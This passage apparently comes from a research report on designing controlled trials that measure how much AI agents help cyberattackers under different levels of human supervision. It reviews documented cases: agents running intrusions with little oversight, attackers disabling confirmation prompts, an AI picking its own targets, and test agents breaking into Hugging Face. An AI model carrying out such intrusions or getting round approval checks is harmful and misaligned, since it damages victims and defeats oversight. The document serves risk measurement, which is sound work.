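| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Anthropic's monitoring | Built tools, read results and took part in intrusions | Searched for software flaws and collected documents while people were away | Unsupervised research, directed intrusions | How often people corrected the research |
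| GTG-50029, a lone political activist | Anthropic's monitoring | Directed the campaign and built tools with Claude | Managed groups of agents that examined targets and checked findings | Goal-level direction with takeover | What he could have done without AI |
| French-speaking credential thief | Files that Cisco Talos recovered | Wrote standing instructions and approved 121 kinds of command in advance | Built the tools and ran approved commands | Between per-action approval and goal-level direction | How often the agent still had to ask, since no conversations survive |

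The Mexican case doesn't fit neatly into a trial that gives each participant one AI, because one model suggested actions and another carried them out. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026) cites "industry reports" for a count of 5,317 AI-executed commands in 34 sessions, or about 156 per session. The published figures don't show whether the operator read every suggestion GPT-4.1 made or just passed it on.

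Agents did nearly all the work when ShinyHunters affiliates stole access tokens from more than 40 organisations over 34 hours. Anthropic adds that operators often may not have understood the systems they were attacking. But the crews still had skills that a CTF doesn't test, such as persuading employees to give them access and pressuring victims to pay, and attackers still need these skills when they give an agent more freedom.

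Different kinds of attackers also use the same tools. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists among ARTEX's users a South Korean gang, a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940, and Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike tracks. Knowing that an attacker used ARTEX therefore reveals little about whether the attacker was a novice, a professional criminal or a spy.

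### When AI only advises or writes code

Other attackers used AI without having it act on the target's systems. Google's threat intelligence team found a North Korean group, UNC2970, using Gemini to research security and defence companies, including their staff's technical jobs and salaries. The group could use this information to plan convincing approaches to employees. This use of AI is close to chat-only advice, and it shows that state teams don't use agents for everything.

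In other cases, AI wrote tools that people then used. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), one developer used AI to produce VoidLink, an attack framework with 88,000 lines of code. Check Point notes that AI's involvement often leaves no trace in the finished program, so investigators who find only the program may not realize that AI helped write it.

Cisco Talos describes a much less skilled person who had AI build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs but understood little about programming. The model produced the basic tool, and he struggled to fix and improve it.

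None of the four trial conditions covers this use of AI as a programmer well, and a chat-only arm that bans code execution would exclude it.

### Which condition fits which attacker

The evidence suggests that novice criminals mostly use goal-level direction, giving the AI many simple orders and rarely taking over the work themselves. The OALABS attacker worked this way. The FBI has also warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). But some novices still use AI mainly to write code, as the man with the Android TVs did.

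Experienced crews also set goals for agents, but they can do more when an agent gets stuck, and they handle the stages that involve victims directly. A novice who can take over from the agent would be a poor substitute for them in a trial. State teams vary most in how they divide the work. GTG-1002 had fixed points for human approval, GTG-20006 chose each target, and UNC2970 used AI for research.

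Investigators disagree about how much the attacker's own skill still matters. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that intent now distinguishes state teams from criminals better than skill does. Cisco Talos found that skill largely determined what people achieved with AI. In the cases it examined, novices built crude tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built highly effective ones.

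The two views partly concern different outcomes. An attacker can break into a poorly defended company without being able to maintain a large piece of software. Anthropic's examples also include people with relevant training. Two members of GTG-10007 were studying computing at university, and one of them had interned at a security company. Their success doesn't show what someone without that background could do. Neither Anthropic nor Cisco Talos compared attackers of different skill on the same targets, as a trial could.

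Of the agent conditions, per-action approval has the least support from real attacks. Anthropic found that the attacker in a 2025 extortion case had disabled confirmation prompts, although people still directed the operation closely. The French-speaking credential thief had exempted many commands from approval. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker who removed the execution permissions from four coding tools. Some attackers may approve each command and perhaps attract less attention.

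### Different supervision at different stages

An attacker can supervise AI closely in some parts of an attack and loosely in others. GTG-1002 let Claude explore networks freely but required approval before exploitation. GTG-20006 chose its targets, then had scheduled jobs renew stolen access and copy data with no human involvement. GTG-10007 left vulnerability research running while its members were away and took a more active part once they were inside a network.

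The low-skilled attacker in the OALABS logs changed the AI's role too. Claude carried out the break-ins. When the attacker wanted to profit from the stolen data, he asked Claude for suggestions, and he would have had to carry out any sale or extortion himself.

The technical work in another Anthropic case, GTG-50020, combined two methods. In one, the operator set the scope of testing for each target and agents did the testing. In the other, agents looked for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision.

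In most of these examples, people decided whom to attack, what to take and how to profit, and delegated the long technical stages in between to AI. A CTF that gives the participant a target and ends at the flag covers only the delegated part. An unsupervised run could realistically imitate that part even if no attacker would leave an entire campaign unsupervised.

Attackers can also change their methods over time. BestHub's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who moved from partly manual testing in December 2025 to an automated system by February 2026. He compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries.

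Check Point's reports suggest a wider shift. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) reported only "early signs" of AI taking part in live attacks. By the next digest, several criminal operations had used Claude Code for weeks at a time. Two months is a short time for criminal practice to change, so some of the difference may reflect what investigators happened to find.

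### How close attacks have come to running unsupervised

The game-account campaign on ARTEX is the closest documented case to a successful unsupervised attack. Spider's Web reports that the operator named 13 websites and told the agents to obtain login data, and that this initial order was enough. The agents worked for about five days and found the data. But a person chose the websites, and Spider's Web doesn't say whether anyone sold or used the logins.

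In another case, an AI picked its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes two autonomous attempts that Unit 42 investigated. Both failed because the targets required a login. Unit 42 called the margin of failure "narrow" and concluded that targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is a prediction about different targets.

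One operation succeeded against targets that a person chose, while another, in which AI chose the targets, failed. None of these accounts documents a campaign in which AI selected the victims, broke in and made a profit without human help. In July 2026, a Check Point executive said that hacking was not yet fully autonomous (Defense One, 2026).

Cisco Talos expects this to change. It points to the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face and argues that criminals will eventually use similar abilities deliberately. The agents' success and AISI's results on Zero Energy make the forecast more plausible. But agents in those tests didn't have to sell stolen data or collect a ransom, and the cryptocurrency campaign shows that hundreds of security findings can still earn nothing.

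### How the cases came to light

Metro Libre's *Un solo ciberdelincuente hackea 9 agencias gubernamentales* describes a Check Point analysis of incidents that included the Mexican breach. Attackers' mistakes and AI companies' monitoring exposed every incident, and the victims' own security controls found none.

How investigators find attackers affects which ones they can study. Exposed servers reveal careless people, who may also be less skilled or less attentive to their agents. Company monitoring reveals people who use commercial models, and it probably detects busy agents more easily than occasional questions. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on her own computer and leaves no files behind may never appear in a report.

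The effect could be large. Suppose 100 attackers use AI only for advice and another 100 give tasks to AI agents. If investigators detect 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, 20 of the 22 cases they report (91%) will involve agents. Readers might conclude that nearly all attackers use agents, although only half do.

Amazon's decoy systems recorded activity by ARTEX agents in October and November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Decoys can catch attackers who make no obvious mistakes and don't use a monitored AI model. But they probably attract people who scan the internet broadly and miss those who pursue a particular organisation.

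Publishers then choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases can show that some attackers work under a supervision condition, but not how common it is. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) does report that hackers mostly use closed models, but its evidence comes from people who accidentally exposed their files.

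Companies may also benefit from dramatic accounts. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 argues that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence, and Check Point sells security products. Check Point said in its July press release that AI was now "running operations as a sole operation", a much stronger claim than the executive's comment to Defense One. But Anthropic had little to gain commercially from revealing that spies had misused its product or that the product had invented results. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't prove that an account is wrong.

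Victim counts need particular care because news outlets report them differently. The Vanguard USA, citing the FBI alert, reports that an attack on a backup service gave ARTEX users access to more than 2,250 customer environments. iAfrica reports that they attempted to access that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised ones, about 7% of the total. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica reports that it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Both outlets attribute their Vapor Panda figures to CrowdStrike, and one may be counting individual systems while the other counts organisations.

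## Choosing the conditions and assigning participants

Most of the documented attackers set goals for an agent, so researchers with little money might compare only that condition with a group that has no AI. They would learn how much the agent helps an operator, but not whether the operator contributed anything or whether a chatbot would have helped as much. Answering each further question requires another condition and more participants.

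### What each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question it answers | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only advice and no AI | How much does advice help someone who still has to carry out every step? | Participants know whether they have AI |
| Per-action approval and chat-only advice | How much more does she achieve when the AI does the work and she checks it? | The AI's tools, and what it can see |
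| Goal-level direction and per-action approval | What happens when the agent no longer has to wait for her? | She can also redirect the agent or take over |
| Goal-level direction and unsupervised run | Do her interventions help? | Little, if both agents start from the same brief |

Chat and agent conditions also differ in the tools the AI can use, so the gap between them is not due to supervision alone.

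An unsupervised arm can show how much of the gain from goal-level direction comes from removing approval and how much from the operator's interventions. If the success rates were 45% with approval, 50% unsupervised and 60% with goal-level direction, removing approval would account for 5 of the 15 points and the operator's interventions for the other 10.

Participants will know whether they have AI, as interviewees told Paskov and colleagues. People who expect help may try harder, so part of any gain over the control group may come from their expectations. Comparing two AI conditions reduces this problem, although people may expect more from an agent than from a chatbot.

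### The harmful-uplift framework

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model beyond what conventional tools allow. They recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Researchers can then calculate two ratios:

uplift ratio = people with AI / people alone

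synergy ratio = people with AI / the better of people alone and AI alone

A synergy ratio above 1 means people and the AI together did better than either alone. The AI-alone score also helps researchers tell whether participants added anything or just relayed the model's answers.

The four configurations extend this framework by splitting "people with AI" into three conditions. The unsupervised run gives the AI-alone score. The success rates in the table are invented.

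| Condition | Success rate | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | – | – | – |
| Chat-only advice | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Per-action approval | 45% | 35 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Goal-level direction with takeover | 60% | 50 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Unsupervised run (AI alone) | 50% | – | – | – |

A team would conclude that people worsen the model's results if it tested only chat-only advice, but that they improve them if it tested only goal-level direction. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to specify agent software and other features of the set-up in advance, but a single combined score would still hide this difference.

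The AI-alone score also depends on the agent program that runs the model. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, existing agent programs did worse than all but two of the human participants, while the researchers' own program came second overall. A better program would raise the AI-alone score and could lower the synergy ratio even if people contributed just as much.

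Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they can exaggerate small gains. A rise from 1% to 5% and one from 15% to 75% both give an uplift ratio of 5, although the gains are 4 and 60 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI has made a new kind of attacker possible, and they recommend the highest level of scrutiny. But a small control group can score zero by chance. If 5% of people could succeed without AI, a group of 30 would still contain no successes about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Researchers should report the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio.

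### Separate groups, repeated sessions and skill tiers

In the simplest design, each participant works under one condition. This prevents participants from carrying knowledge from one condition to another, but differences in their skill make the effect of the AI harder to detect.

Researchers can remove much of the variation between participants by having each person try several conditions and comparing her results across them. However, an operator who reads an agent's log in the morning may learn a method that she can use without AI in the afternoon. Giving her a new challenge each time stops her from reusing the answer, though she can still reuse the method. The challenges will also vary in difficulty, so researchers should rotate them across the conditions.

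They can limit the effects of practice and tiredness by balancing the order. With four conditions, four sequences are enough:

| Sequence | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI | Chat | Goal-level | Approval |
| B | Chat | Approval | No AI | Goal-level |
| C | Approval | Goal-level | Chat | No AI |
| D | Goal-level | No AI | Approval | Chat |

Each condition appears once in every session and directly follows each of the others once. Practice therefore gives no condition an advantage if it improves everyone's results equally.

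Balancing the order of conditions works less well when participants learn more from one condition than from another. Suppose 50% of people succeed with an agent and 30% without AI, but using the agent first raises later success without AI to 40%. If half the participants start with each condition, the average success rate without AI will be 35%, and the measured uplift will be 15 points instead of 20. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first sessions, before anyone has learned from another condition, but they can't use those sessions to compare the same person across conditions.

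Meta's hacking trial used the same 62 volunteers in each stage, according to Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier studies. A design like this needs to vary the order of the stages between volunteers, because if they all started without AI, they would have had some practice by the time they received it.

Researchers can assign people within skill tiers in either design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and AI experience before assigning them. For trials with fewer than 500 people, it recommends randomly assigning participants in blocks within each tier. A block of eight novices, for example, would supply two people to each of four conditions. This prevents one group from getting most of the skilled participants by chance.

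AI experience should have its own tiers, separate from hacking skill, because a security expert could be a beginner with agents and a frequent chatbot user could know nothing about hacking. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it.

### How many participants

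The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect and on two kinds of error. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the approximate number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

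where z₁ is 1.96 for the 5% level or 2.81 for the guidelines' 0.5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect 50% against 30% at the 5% level, researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.20² ≈ 90.2,

or 91 people in each group. The table extends this to four groups of people: one without AI and three under supervised conditions.

| Significance level | Power | People per group | Four groups |
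|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 91 | 364 |
| 5%, corrected for three comparisons | 80% | 121 | 484 |
| 5% | 95% | 150 | 600 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 154 | 616 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 228 | 912 |

The correction divides the 5% level by three, because a trial that makes several comparisons has more chances of a false alarm.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the 0.5% significance level because false positives in a new field could set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they recommend the 5% level with at least 95% power. They also want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results, since strict corrections can hide real risks. The two approaches require almost the same number of people, 154 and 150 per group, but a p-value of 0.02 would be significant only at the 5% level.

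In a trial that informs safety decisions, missing a danger seems more concerning than raising a false alarm, to the extent that developers can reverse a precaution more easily than a release. But a false alarm also does harm, especially if it delays a model that defenders would use. Reporting the estimated uplift with its confidence interval lets readers apply either standard.

Past studies have been much smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial that divided 110 people equally among four groups would have only about a 34% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 30% in two of the groups, at the 5% significance level.

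Detecting smaller differences takes many more participants. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 40% takes 385 people per group at the 5% significance level and 80% power. This matters most when comparing the agent conditions, because the model does most of the work in every arm.

Comparing uplift between skill tiers takes even more people. The guidelines estimate that this takes about four times the sample, which is right if the gap between the tiers' gains is as large as the overall gain. If the gap is half as large, the trial needs about 16 times the sample. In RAND's trial of 157 people, novices gained 13 points more than technical participants on the easiest chain. If success rates were around 25%, a trial would need about 1,400 people to detect a gap of that size reliably.

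Testing each person in both conditions can reduce the number of participants needed. To compare success rates of 50% and 30% in separate groups, researchers need 182 people in total. With repeated sessions, researchers need about 96 if a person's result in one condition doesn't predict their result in the other. They need about 57 if only 5% of people succeed in the 30% condition but fail in the 50% condition. The two smaller figures assume that learning doesn't carry over from one session to the next.

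Even a large trial can fail to show differences between conditions if its challenges are too hard or too easy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of participants with language models completed the whole laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. With so few successes in either group, smaller gains would be hard to detect from completion rates. In contrast, when Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to an agent, it solved them all. A trial using those challenges could hardly show that human help improved the agent's results, because there would be no failures for operators to correct.

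A single challenge is unlikely to suit every condition, because one that an agent solves half the time may be almost impossible for a novice without AI. Researchers can give each participant challenges at several levels of difficulty, but three results from one person provide less information than one result from each of three people, because a skilled participant will tend to do well on every challenge.

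### Letting participants choose

Real attackers can change how closely they supervise an AI agent whenever they like, and a free-choice condition lets participants do the same. Participants can ask for advice, approve actions, give the agent a goal or leave it alone, and software records each change.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking competition that offered a similar choice. Teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. For each one, they could work with an AI themselves, run an agent without human help, or combine the two.

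| Way of working | Teams | Mean challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working with AI | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

These figures are weak evidence that autonomy helps. Only five teams used agents, and Xi and colleagues warn that teams that chose more autonomy probably had more security experience and engineering skill. The table also omits 16 of the 38 participating teams because they made no valid submission or solved no challenges. If some of those 16 built agents that solved nothing, the average for autonomous agents is too high. The organisers also offered bonus credit for autonomous approaches, which may have influenced the teams' choices.

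A trial can avoid some of these problems by treating free choice of supervision level as a single condition and randomly assigning people to it. Suppose 52% of them succeed, compared with 60% of people assigned to goal-level direction. The researchers can conclude that free choice lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points relative to goal-level direction. They can't tell which choices were responsible, because people may have returned to the chatbot when their agent was already failing.

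Free choice is therefore the most realistic condition for estimating what people would do with a product, but it is a poor way to learn why they succeed. Its results may also become outdated sooner than those of the other conditions, because people's habits can change even if the model doesn't. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, some teams' habits changed within 24 hours.

### Weighting results by attacker type

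A policymaker may want one figure for the overall threat. Researchers could take the uplift for each type of attacker at the level of supervision that type usually chooses, multiply it by a weight, and add the results.

| Attacker type | Uplift in points | Weight by number of attackers | Weight by expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice criminals | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Experienced criminal crews | 15 | 18% | 50% |
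| State teams | 5 | 2% | 30% |
| Weighted uplift | | 35 points | 17 points |

Weighting by damage instead of numbers halves the overall figure, although the trial's results are the same. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives reasons to consider both weightings. Practical constraints limit how often attackers can use a capability, and the harm varies greatly from one capability to another.

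Neither set of weights has a reliable source, because the published cases are not a representative sample of attackers. The uplift figures are also uncertain, because researchers can't recruit real attackers and instead rely on students, professionals and other substitutes, whose motives and constraints are different. The figure for state teams would be mostly guesswork.

The combined result in this example must lie between 5 and 40 points, whatever the weights. Researchers can publish the separate results first, then show how the combined result changes under several plausible sets of weights. If a decision depends on which set they use, the trial results alone aren't enough to make it.

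### A small trial and a large one

A trial with 60 participants could obtain all three scores that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Researchers would assign participants in blocks within skill tiers, 30 to work without AI and 30 to work under goal-level direction. Each person in the agent group would write a brief, and software would start six copies of the agent on separate servers. The participant would supervise one copy, and the other five would run alone. This would produce 150 unsupervised runs from participants' briefs without requiring a second session.

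The small trial would have about 80% power at the 5% level to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% without AI to 40% with the agent. It would not test chat-only advice or per-action approval. It could miss a moderate benefit from the operator's interventions, because the success rate estimated from 30 supervised sessions could be off by about 18 points in either direction. The unsupervised copies might also do worse than usual if participants wrote shorter briefs, expecting to correct the agent later.

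A large trial could assign 770 people to five groups of 154: no AI, chat-only advice, per-action approval, goal-level direction and free choice. It would use challenges of several difficulties and also run copies of the AI without supervision, starting from the goal-level group's briefs. For each pair of human groups, the trial would have 80% power to detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 30% at the 0.5% significance level. Correcting for four planned comparisons would raise the total to 955 people. Only three of the 16 studies in Paskov and colleagues' sample had more than 1,000 participants.

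Even this trial could not separate the effect of the agent's tools from the effect of supervision. It would also be too small to detect most ten-point differences between conditions or to compare the conditions' effects across skill tiers. Its participants would not be real attackers.

Newer models would probably be available by the time the trial ended. The researchers could repeat the unsupervised runs with a new model in days, but would have to recruit new people to repeat the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from new models, and running human trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set threshold. Researchers would first need results from several comparable trials. They would also need a separate prediction for each level of supervision, since a model with a higher benchmark score might do much better as an agent but barely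 help an operator who has to carry out its advice herself.
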